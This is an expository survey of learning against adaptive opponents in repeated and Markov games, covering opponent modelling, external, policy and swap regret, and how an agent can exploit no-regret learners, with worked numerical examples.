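In matching pennies, let θ be the agent's probability of showing heads, and suppose it faces one of two opponents. The first shows heads 90 per cent of the time, and the second shows tails 90 per cent of the time. The gradient is 1.6 against the first opponent and −1.6 against the second. With α = 0.31, an agent that starts at one half reaches almost pure heads or pure tails in a single update and then earns about 0.8 a round against either opponent. An agent that starts at pure heads also earns 0.8 against the first opponent, but against the second, one update only takes it back to about one half, where it earns zero. One half is therefore the better starting point, because it is close to the best response to either opponent, even though it earns nothing before the update.

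Papoudakis and colleagues cite experiments with simulated walking robots in which networks that simply reacted to changes could not adapt within a few updates. Al-Shedivat and colleagues extended MAML to changing opponents in 2018. They assume that the opponent changes only between periods of play, and their agents need a separate set of updates for each new period. More recent agents, such as the StratFormer network of Caen and colleagues, avoid these updates by taking the opponent's past behaviour as an input.

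### Modelling how the opponent learns

Most of these methods model the opponent as switching abruptly between fixed policies. But an opponent that is learning changes its policy a little after almost every game, and its next policy depends on what has just happened.

If the opponent's policy changes slowly and steadily, an agent using even a simple window may lose little. For example, if the opponent's probability of heads falls by one percentage point a round, an agent with a 20-round window switches to tails about ten rounds late. But the probability is still close to 50 per cent in those rounds, so the delay reduces the agent's total payoff by only about 2, compared with 11 for the sudden change. Predicting the trend matters more when a small change in the opponent's policy has a large effect on the agent's payoff, or when the agent needs time to prepare its response.

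Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, trained a network to track this kind of change. After each episode, the network summarises what happened and updates a vector that represents the opponent. It trains on recordings of opponents learning from beginning to end, so its updates imitate how those opponents learn. The agent then combines the vector with events in the current episode to predict the opponent's next action.

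They tested this in a game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker away from one of two landmarks without knowing which one is the goal. Over 15 runs, the full model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately than a version that did not follow the attacker's learning. More accurate models also led to better play. But all the attackers learned by the same algorithm, so the experiment did not test whether the model could follow a different kind of learner. An agent with a reliable model of this kind could also choose its actions to steer what the opponent learns.

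### When testing a policy helps the opponent

An opponent may change its policy because the agent has been testing it. For example, during a 120,000-hand match against professionals, the poker program Libratus computed new responses between sessions to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A player who tried an unusual bet to find a weakness could therefore help Libratus fix it.

In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study this problem with a simple game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by removing two, so the agent can leave four stones or five. Either way, the agent wins only if the opponent's next move is a mistake. The opponent becomes less likely to make that mistake each time it faces the same position.

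Suppose the opponent initially makes a mistake 80 per cent of the time when the agent leaves four stones, and each game reduces this probability by 1 per cent of its current value. After 29 games, the agent has won about 70 per cent of them, but its chance of winning the next one has fallen to just below 60 per cent, so its past win rate overstates how well the policy now works.

Lyu and Xu consider an agent that tries policies in practice games and then either chooses one for the next game or abstains. The agent sets a target, such as a 60 per cent chance of winning, and an error tolerance ε. The probability of choosing a policy that has fallen below the target must be at most ε. If a good enough policy exists and does not weaken too quickly, the agent should also find one with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that once an opponent has corrected a weakness, the policy that exploited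 it stays at or below the target for as long as the agent keeps using it.

No stopping rule that the opponent can predict meets both requirements. Suppose the agent stops when it has won 18 of its last 20 games. An opponent that knows the rule can keep making its mistake until the 18th win, then correct it before the next game. More evidence doesn't help, because all of it comes from before the correction. Tossing a coin to decide whether to use the policy doesn't help either if the opponent can still predict when the agent will stop. With ε = 0.05, an agent using any such rule would have to reject even an excellent, unchanging policy at least 95 per cent of the time.

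The agent therefore has to keep its stopping time secret and spread its choice over many possible times. Otherwise, the opponent could guess the time and correct its mistake then. With ε = 0.05, the agent can have at most a 5 per cent chance of choosing the policy after any one game, so it needs at least 19 possible stopping times to reach a total of 95 per cent.

Lyu and Xu's method, SPAR, achieves this with a private random threshold:

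1. The agent secretly draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. It keeps a measure of the evidence that the policy beats the target, which rises after each win and falls after each loss. This measure has a cap close to ε.
3. If a win takes the measure above the cap, the agent adds the excess to a running total and returns the measure to the cap.
4. When the total reaches the secret number, the agent stops and chooses the policy.

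The total grows by at most ε in any game, so the opponent cannot pick a moment when the agent is very likely to stop. After the opponent corrects its mistake, losses tend to lower the evidence, and the total is expected to grow by at most ε from then on. The probability of a wrong choice is therefore at most ε.

This protection requires many games. If the target is q and the policy starts Δ above it, the number needed is proportional to

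q(1 − q) / (εΔ²)

Halving the tolerance doubles the number of games, and halving the advantage quadruples it. If the agent knew that its opponent never changed, it could replace 1/ε with log(1/ε), which reduces that factor from 100 to 4.6 when ε = 0.01. Without that knowledge, it needs the larger number of games even if the opponent never changes, because it cannot rule out a change just after its last observation.

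The theory gives these proportions much more precisely than the actual numbers. For a target of 60 per cent, an advantage of 5 percentage points and ε = 0.05, Lyu and Xu's bounds imply that the agent needs at least 120 games in the worst case, and that 102,400 are enough if the advantage lasts. The bounds also imply that if the opponent learns so fast that each game can reduce the policy's chance of winning by more than about 0.04 percentage points, no method can meet both requirements against every such opponent.

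In simulations with a target win rate of 60 per cent, the agent had to find the one good policy among two or four. SPAR chose correctly in 94.5 to 97.1 per cent of runs. In the two settings where the good policy declined gradually, SPAR used about 13,000 to 15,000 games on average. These opponents learned slowly enough for such long tests, since the good policy stayed above the target for more than 50,000 games. In the third setting, a standard test chose correctly in only 53.3 per cent of runs, but it was set to detect a win rate of 65 per cent and the good policy's rate had fallen to 62 per cent.

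An agent has much less time when its opponent learns fast. Lyu and Xu also used matches of rock-paper-scissors that 21 people had played against a simple bot. The bot compares each of a player's moves with the one before and keeps three counts: how often the player made the same move again, chose what would have beaten it, or chose what it would have beaten. It predicts the most frequent of these three choices and plays the move that beats it. Each replay started from the bot's counts after round 100 of a recorded match. The selection method then played in place of the person, with the three choices as its candidate policies.

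Suppose the counts are 40 for repeating the previous move, 35 for playing the move that beats it and 25 for playing the move that loses to it. The bot predicts a repeat, and the third option beats its reply. An agent that keeps choosing the third option wins 15 rounds in a row, which brings that option's count level with the count for repeating. After one more round, the bot predicts the third option and beats it every time.

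Lyu and Xu's full method screens several policies before applying SPAR to one. With a target of 55 per cent and 80 more rounds available, it made a correct choice in 8.8 per cent of replays, compared with 4.8 per cent for the same standard test. With 200 rounds available, the full method's success rate fell to 1.6 per cent, and the other methods always abstained. Because more rounds were available, the full method screened the first policy for 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn. The full method did better than the others at every target tested, but at this target it usually failed to find a policy that would still work.

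Part of the difficulty comes from looking for a single choice that the agent can repeat. An agent that knew the bot's rule could keep the same counts, predict the bot's next move and beat it in every round except when the highest counts were tied.

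## What can be guaranteed without a model of the opponent?

An agent with no model of its opponent can still guarantee a total payoff close to that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. But this benchmark doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted if the agent had always played that action. If the benchmark includes those reactions, the agent can guarantee little without some assumption about them.

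### The best fixed action in hindsight

External regret compares the agent's total payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against the actions the opponent actually took. If r(a, o) is the agent's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays o, then after T rounds

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ r(a, oₜ) − Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ)

Suppose the opponent shows heads in 600 of 1,000 rounds of matching pennies. Always showing heads would have earned 200, so an agent that earned 150 has an external regret of 50. A no-regret learner is a player whose external regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

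The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. It uses losses between 0 and 1, so the agent first rescales its payoffs. It then does the following:

1. Give each of the K actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss that action had or would have had, and η is the learning rate.

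In a repeated game with known payoffs, the agent can work out the loss of every action once it has seen the opponent's move.

The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) bound the regret by tracking the sum of the weights. This sum falls quickly when the agent loses a lot, because the agent then has high weights on bad actions. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best action, which depends only on that action's own losses. The agent's losses therefore cannot exceed those of the best action by much. The sharpest version of the bound, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, is

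expected external regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

Choosing η = √(8 ln K / T) reduces the right-hand side to √(T ln K / 2). With two actions and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 19, or less than 0.02 a round. An agent that doesn't know how long the game will last can lower η as it plays. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) gives a bound of √(T ln K) on its regret in that case, or about 26 in this example.

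The proof works for any sequence of losses, so it needs no assumption about the opponent. The opponent may know the algorithm and study every earlier round, as long as it moves before seeing the agent's random draw in that round.

In a zero-sum game, a regret bound both protects the agent and lets it profit from the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs from −1 to 1, the bound on regret over 1,000 rounds is about 47. Some fixed action always at least breaks even in hindsight, so the agent's expected total is never below about −47. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the expected total is at least about 953. Ganzfried and Sandholm's budget rule would average zero against the same opponent.

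The benchmark is weak if the opponent changes. The earlier opponent in matching pennies shows heads 90 per cent of the time for 100 rounds and 30 per cent afterwards. Over 300 rounds it shows heads about 150 times, so either fixed action earns about zero. An agent that switched at the right moment would have earned about 160, but low external regret only ensures that the agent roughly breaks even.

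### Why external regret misleads when the opponent reacts

After T rounds of mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, the agent has earned 3T. Its external regret is T, because defecting every round against the same opponent moves would have earned 4T. But if the agent had actually defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated only in the first round, and the agent would have earned 4 + (T − 1).

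With these payoffs, each round the agent cooperates adds exactly 1 to its external regret, whatever the opponent does. A no-regret learner must therefore almost stop cooperating. In a 1,000-round game, an agent using multiplicative weights with the learning rate above cooperates about 37 times, mostly near the beginning. Against tit-for-tat it earns about 1,080 points, whereas constant cooperation would have earned 3,000.

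Arora, Dekel and Tewari trace the problem to the comparison itself. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the agent's payoff in round t after it has played a₁ to aₜ, with the opponent's reactions included. External regret compares the agent's payoff with rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), as if the agent could secretly play a while the opponent reacted to something else. Policy regret changes the whole sequence:

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

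For 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the agent's options in opposite orders:

| Agent | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1,003 | 0 | 1,997 |

No agent can do well by both measures here, because low external regret requires it to defect nearly always. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if the opponent is also a no-regret learner from a certain broad class. Such an opponent hardly changes its play in response to the last few rounds, so it is almost oblivious over short periods, though it may still react strongly over longer ones.

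Policy regret, as defined here, still compares the agent only with constant actions. Against tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, constant cooperation earns 3 a round and has no policy regret, even though alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 3.5.

### Opponents with short memories

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent that may punish an early move forever. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore assume that each payoff depends only on the agent's current action and its previous m actions.

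Their method runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm on batches of τ rounds instead of single rounds. The agent repeats one action throughout each batch and gives the algorithm the average loss as if it came from one round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only that action, so the agent gets what it would have got by always playing it. Against tit-for-tat, a long batch of cooperation earns an average payoff of about 3 a round and a long batch of defection about 1, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

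If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the slower version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches waste fewer rounds on transitions but give the algorithm fewer results to learn from. Arora, Dekel and Tewari apply the method to Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for agents that see only their own losses. With batches of the best length, policy regret is at most about

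(m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

This bound grows more slowly than T, so its average per round goes to zero. With two actions and m = 1, it comes to 0.43 a round after 1,000 rounds and 0.043 after a million. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs range from 0 to 4, this is 1.7 and 0.17 points a round. The guarantee for 1,000 rounds is nearly useless, since mutual cooperation earns only 2 points a round more than mutual defection.

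The assumption also excludes more opponents than the term "short memory" suggests. Tit-for-tat satisfies it, but grim trigger does not. Even the one-round version of grim trigger violates it, because that version also reacts to its own past defections.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that the T^(2/3) growth rate of regret is close to the best possible. Suppose the agent incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, which is a simple case of an opponent with one round of memory. The losses of two actions rise and fall together at random, but one action's loss is always lower by T^(−1/3). An agent that stays with one action sees only the common movement, so it has to switch to find out which is better.

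For a million rounds, the difference is 0.01, and the agent needs about 10,000 switches to detect it, which adds about 10,000 to its loss. Otherwise, it may lose an extra 0.01 in most rounds, for a similar total. This proof allows losses to drift without limit, but *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1.

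The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Opponent | Agent sees the loss of every action | Agent sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a cost for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers the agent's last m actions (m at least 2) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

The difficulty in the third row remains even when the agent sees the loss of every action. The agent learns what a different action would have earned in the current round, but not how the opponent would have reacted to it afterwards.

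Batching is not quite optimal. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the best achievable rate with switching costs is (T/log T)^(2/3), up to a constant factor. Gan's algorithm switches at most four times within each block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to losses just before and after a switch. The common movement has little time to change the losses between those rounds, so the comparison between actions is more accurate. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithm reduces the rate by a factor of about 5.6.

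Another approach is to assume a limit on how strongly the opponent reacts. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the opponent unlimited memory as long as the total effect of past play on the agent's losses over T rounds grows no faster than √T. A large market might meet this condition if the agent's orders barely move prices. Tit-for-tat does not meet it, because each of the agent's moves can change its next payoff by 3 points, so the total can grow in proportion to T.

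### Markov games and consistent opponents

In a Markov game, the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode. The opponent may react to the policies the agent used in earlier episodes and also to the current one, as if the agent had announced it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show how policy regret depends on what the agent can assume about these reactions. In the table, S is the number of states, H the number of steps per episode, A and B the numbers of actions for the agent and the opponent, and T the number of episodes. The table again omits constants and logarithms.

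| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least T |
| Limited memory | At least √T times a factor exponential in H |
| Limited memory, fixed response rule | At least T or A^(HS), whichever is smaller |
| Memory of one policy, fixed rule, consistent | At most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT) |
| Memory of m policies, fixed rule, consistent | At most (m − 1)H²SAB + √(H³SAB) (SAB(H + √S) + H²) √(T/d*) |

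**Unlimited memory.** The opponent can remember the agent's first policy and punish it in every later episode, as in an ordinary repeated game.

The limited-memory row includes the oblivious opponent that varies freely between episodes, for example because the agent meets a different, unidentified opponent each time. When the numbers of states, steps and opponent policies are equal, the exponential factor is √(A^H), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With two actions and 20 steps, the agent may need around a million episodes before its average regret becomes small.

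**Limited memory and a fixed response rule.** The opponent now always reacts the same way to the same policies, but its reactions to two nearly identical policies may be unrelated. It could reward just one policy, like the earlier opponent with a password. In a game with five states, five steps and two actions, the agent has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, deterministic policies to try. The lower bound holds even if the opponent reveals its full policy after every episode, because this doesn't show how it would have reacted to a different policy from the agent.

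**Memory of one policy, with consistency.** An opponent is consistent if its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the agent's policies prescribe for that state and step. The agent in the example then has only 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 reactions to learn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm estimates each reaction from the opponent's observed actions, then chooses the policy whose payoff could plausibly be highest given the data. If the opponent also has two actions, the formula in the table falls below the largest possible regret after roughly 10,000 episodes.

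**Longer memory, with consistency** An opponent that remembers several policies keeps reacting to the old ones for some episodes after the learner changes policy. A second algorithm therefore changes policy rarely and discards poor policies in stages. Its bound depends on d*, roughly the lowest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches a given state and action. If d* is 0.01, the bound for the same small game becomes informative only after about 290 million episodes. Trying all 34 million policies once would take fewer episodes, but in larger games the number of policies grows much faster than the bound.

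Both algorithms also search the whole set of policies for the best one, so they can be impractical to run even when they need few episodes.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents will tend to be consistent, but an opponent that plans ahead may not be. Suppose the opponent chooses between two roads in the first step and the agent blocks one of them in the second. If the agent changes which road it blocks, the opponent should change its first move, even though the agent's policy for the first step hasn't changed. Companies that compete in several markets can also be inconsistent, by answering a price cut in one market with a price cut in another. The guarantees extend to opponents that are approximately consistent, but an error then remains in every episode, however long the agent learns.

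*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the theory to hidden states and replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. Under this condition, a slight change in how the opponent expects the agent to behave at some step can only slightly change the opponent's action probabilities at that step. If the agent's observations also reveal enough about the hidden state, policy regret grows as √T, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The result also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually. However, an opponent that always plays an exact best response violates smoothness. In matching pennies, for example, it switches from heads to tails as soon as the agent's probability of heads passes one half.

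### Comparing the agent with policies that react

Liu and colleagues return to ordinary repeated games and use a stronger benchmark than constant actions. Their Repeated Policy Regret compares the agent's payoff with the payoff from the best sequence of policies it could have followed. Those policies may react to the history, and the opponent reacts to them in turn. If two players both play tit-for-tat, neither could have gained except by defecting in the last round, so each has a Repeated Policy Regret of 1 however long the game lasts.

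Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret of this kind requires three restrictions:

- The comparison policies may change only slowly. Otherwise the benchmark could include a player that guesses every toss correctly in a coin-guessing game, while the opponent keeps the agent's success rate at one half or less.
- The comparison policies may not have perfect memory. A single fixed policy could otherwise use the length of the history as a clock and make the same correct guesses.
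- The opponent may not have perfect memory either. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma either copies the agent's first move or does the reverse, then repeats its own action for ever. The agent doesn't know which rule applies when it makes its first move. In the worse case it averages at most 2.5 a round, when the right opening would have earned it at least 3.

For their algorithms, Liu and colleagues define the memory restriction as the fading-memory condition described earlier, or a related one. One algorithm assumes access to a solver that can find the best policy even when the optimisation problem has many local optima. Learning is therefore possible in principle, but the solver may need too much computation.

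Another algorithm improves the agent's policy by small gradient steps. Its guarantee uses a weaker benchmark, in which the agent changes its policy in only one round at a time. With two players, the guarantee applies only if the probability of each of the opponent's actions differs by a factor of at most 8/7 between any two histories. The most reactive opponent this allows in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 53.3 per cent of the time after some histories and 46.7 per cent after others. By cooperating, the agent gives up 1 point and raises its expected payoff in the next round by at most 0.2, with even smaller effects later. It should therefore always defect against these opponents, so the guarantee doesn't cover any opponent whose reactions make cooperation worthwhile.

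The constants are also very large. If the agent takes m earlier rounds into account, its average regret in a game with two players and two actions each is at most about

4^(m+1) √(P/T) + (5/8)^(m+1)

where P limits how much the comparison policies may change in total, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the opponent is as reactive as the condition allows. To bring the second term below 0.1, the agent needs m = 4. With P = 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 as well takes about 100 million rounds, or more than three years at one round a second. For 0.01, the number of rounds rises to about 10¹⁶. The bound is sublinear throughout, but it promises nothing useful within any game the agent could finish. The algorithm may learn much faster than this in practice.

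The remaining algorithm minimises Repeated Policy Regret directly if the opponent changes its policy slowly. It treats the last M rounds as a state and optimises the long-run frequency of each combination of state and actions. The guarantee also requires the opponent to play every action with at least some minimum probability after every history. Tit-for-tat with occasional random mistakes would qualify, so the guarantee covers some opponents with which cooperation is beneficial.

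Both the gradient method and this last algorithm use the opponent's action probabilities after every possible history, which they receive at the end of each round. In ordinary play, an agent sees only the action the opponent took after the history that occurred. To use these methods, it would have to estimate the other probabilities, which means building an opponent model.

Liu and colleagues tested the gradient method in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each earns 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter earns 0.8. A player that considers only the current round should hunt stag only if it expects the other to do so with probability above 2/3. In 10,000 runs from random starting policies, with memories of one to three rounds, pairs of agents using the method reached the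 better equilibrium more often. But both players used the same algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how it performs against a different kind of opponent.

### Guarantees that adapt to how much the opponent varies

Most of these bounds assume the worst opponent in some class, so they may be too pessimistic about an opponent that hardly changes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, published in February 2026, makes the benchmark depend on how much the opponent varied. It studies agents that see states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. In that setting, achieving low external regret may take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. Earlier work therefore compared the agent only with the value of the game, which leaves out any gain from exploiting the opponent's mistakes.

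The new measure, empirical Nash-value regret, uses the value of a restricted game in which the opponent may choose, at each state, only among the policies it used there during the match. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the agent's benchmark is 0.2 a round instead of zero. If the opponent sometimes shows heads 60 per cent of the time and sometimes 90 per cent, the benchmark is still 0.2, because always showing heads earns at least that much against either. If the two rates are 30 and 90 per cent, no single policy wins on average against both, and the benchmark falls to zero.

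Over K episodes, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than the smaller of

√K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK)

where C measures the variation in the opponent's policies and L counts how often it switches, with one fixed policy counting as L = 1. The agent doesn't need to know either number in advance. Leaving out the factors that depend on the size of the game, a million episodes give a regret of about 1,000 against a fixed opponent, 2,000 if L is 4, and 10,000 in the worst case.

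This benchmark accounts for how the opponent reacts within an episode, but not for how the agent's policy affects the opponent's choice of policy in later episodes. Suppose each episode is a short prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in all later episodes. The benchmark is calculated against the policies the opponent actually used, so after the agent's first defection it falls to 1 a round. The agent can then have almost no regret while earning a third of what it could have earned by cooperating.

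## Can a player profit from knowing that its opponent is a no-regret learner?

A player can often profit from knowing that its opponent is a no-regret learner. If the player uses the same mix of actions in every round, the learner eventually plays its best response to that mix, so the player can choose a mix that leads to a favourable response. Against many standard learners, the player can sometimes earn even more by changing its play partway through the match.

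### Committing to a mix

In the game below, the agent chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The agent always earns 1 more by playing U than D. The opponent's best reply to U is Left, so the agent earns 2 in the only equilibrium. The agent would earn another 2 if the opponent chose Right, but the opponent does better with Right than Left only if the agent is likely enough to play D.

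Suppose the agent commits to playing U with probability p, and the opponent knows it. The opponent expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it chooses Right if p is below one half. The agent then earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, or 3.49 if p is 0.49. If p is one half, the opponent is indifferent, and the agent earns 3.5 if the opponent still chooses Right. This is the agent's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a mixed action when the opponent best-responds and breaks ties in the agent's favour.

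The agent can compute this value efficiently. For each of the opponent's actions, it finds the most profitable mix of its own actions to which that action is a best response, then picks the best of these mixes. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a simple proof that the agent never earns less by committing than it would in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator may privately recommend an action to each player.

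In a repeated game the agent doesn't need to announce its commitment. If it plays U 42 per cent of the time, the learner loses an average of 0.16 each time it plays Left. A no-regret learner can't keep losing this much a round, so Left has to become rare. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an agent can average as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The proof assumes that, for each of the learner's actions, no mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

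The agent needs a safety margin, because a learner that loses little by a wrong reply can keep making it for a long time. Over 10,000 rounds, the earlier bound on the regret of multiplicative weights is about 59. With p = 0.49, the learner loses only 0.02 each time it plays Left, so it could play Left in about 2,900 rounds without exceeding the bound, and the agent is guaranteed an average of only 2.90. With p = 0.42, the learner could play Left in only about 370 rounds, and the guarantee rises to 3.35. Over a million rounds, the agent can raise p to about 0.476 and guarantee itself an average of 3.45.

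Each play of D adds 1 to the agent's external regret, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent also used a no-regret algorithm, it would stop playing D, the opponent would learn to play Left, and the agent would earn 2.

The guarantee also depends on there being only one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners react to each other and cycle through three outcomes, with payoffs to the agent of 0, 0 and −1. Any Nash equilibrium between the two learners would have given the agent 0. The agent can still guarantee a lower value, calculated by assuming that the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

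### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues show that the agent cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in a zero-sum game, or in any game where the no-regret learner has only two actions. The limit in the game above is therefore 3.5. When the learner has three actions and is mean-based, the agent can sometimes exceed its Stackelberg value. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based.

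Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains the method with a version of Deng and colleagues' example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but its Stackelberg value is zero. If the agent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and if it plays Bottom less often, Right earns the agent nothing on average.

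Now suppose the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner in total:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

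After 500 rounds of Top, Middle's record is so poor that it takes another 500 rounds to recover. The learner plays Right for 450 of those rounds, and the agent earns 2 in each, which averages 0.9 a round over the whole match. Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities more gradually, but at its usual learning rate the same plan still earns the agent about 0.57 a round against it.

The learner ends with a total of zero, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a linear program for the highest average payoff an agent could get against any no-regret learner. In this game this limit is about 1.05, though reaching it may require a learner designed for the purpose.

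Deng and colleagues find the best plan against a mean-based learner by treating the learner's running totals as a state that the agent steers with its actions. The best plan can be very hard to compute in large games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a plan whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the agent knows exactly how the learner works. The hard cases are games whose number of actions grows with the length of the match, so the result doesn't rule out planning in a small game like this one. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, because a best reply to the learner's current probabilities always earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's low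 regret prevents any plan from earning much more.

### How low swap regret protects the learner

In the example, the learner played Right only when the agent was playing Bottom. If it had played Middle in those rounds instead, it would have earned 450 more. External regret, with its single fixed action, misses this. Swap regret lets the comparison replace each action separately:

swap regret = max_f Σₜ [ u(f(bₜ), aₜ) − u(bₜ, aₜ) ]

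Here aₜ and bₜ are the actions of the agent and the learner in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and f is any rule that assigns a replacement to each of the learner's actions, such as "Middle whenever I played Right". The learner has low swap regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Hartline attributes the protection to fresh data. A learner with low swap regret judges each action by the rounds in which it played that action. When the learner first switches to Right, it judges Right only by rounds in which the agent played Bottom, so Middle soon looks better. The learner then moves to Middle, and the agent's plan fails because it now earns −2 a round.

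Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret limits the agent to its Stackelberg value in every game. The argument is short:

1. Group the rounds by the learner's action.
2. Within each group, the frequencies of the agent's actions form a mix.
3. Low swap regret means that the learner's action in each sizeable group is nearly a best response to that mix. Otherwise, replacing it throughout the group would have gained the learner a lot.
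4. Each group therefore looks like a commitment that the learner has answered correctly, and no such commitment earns the agent more than its Stackelberg value.

When the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Comparing its play with "always Left" changes only the rounds in which it played Right, so the comparison is the same as swapping Right for Left.

According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), a no-regret learner can keep an agent from exceeding its Stackelberg value only if the learner has low swap regret. Low regret over every stretch of the match is not enough. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a three-by-three game in which the learner has this property because it keeps adjusting its probabilities in the direction that would have raised its payoff.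 The agent still averages 1/2, above its Stackelberg value of 1/3, by switching actions whenever the learner puts all its probability on one action.

A learner can obtain low swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each of its actions, with each copy handling the rounds in which the learner plays that action. With k actions, this raises the bound on average regret by a factor of about √k. But if the players have budgets for the whole match, no learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because it cannot know whether to spend now or save. Fikioris and colleagues give a different algorithm for such games that still limits the agent to about what it could earn by committing to a strategy.

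The learner can also remain exploitable for a very long time. Hartline shows that the agent's average payoff can exceed its Stackelberg value by up to C times the learner's average swap regret, where C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In his example, the agent always plays one row. The learner earns 0 from Left and ε from Right, while the agent earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right. The agent's Stackelberg value is zero, but the learner loses only ε each time it plays Left, so it may be slow to switch to Right.

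Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate suited to payoffs between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent's average takes about 87,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. If ε is 0.001, it takes about 8.7 million. The learner loses at most ε a round in the meantime, so the delay matters mainly to someone who wants to limit the agent's gains.

### When the agent doesn't know the learner's payoffs

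To choose its mix in the first game, the agent had to know that the learner switches to Right when p falls below one half. An agent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can try different mixes and watch the replies. But the learner may be responding to the whole history of play, not to the mix the agent is currently testing.

Brown and colleagues solve this by playing each test mix until it makes up most of the rounds so far. If that share must be 90 per cent, each test multiplies the length of the match by ten. Starting with a test of 100 rounds, six tests would take 10 million rounds and locate the switching point to within 1/64. In general, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of tests. If the learner has low regret over every stretch of the match, the tests can stay short and the total grows only polynomially.

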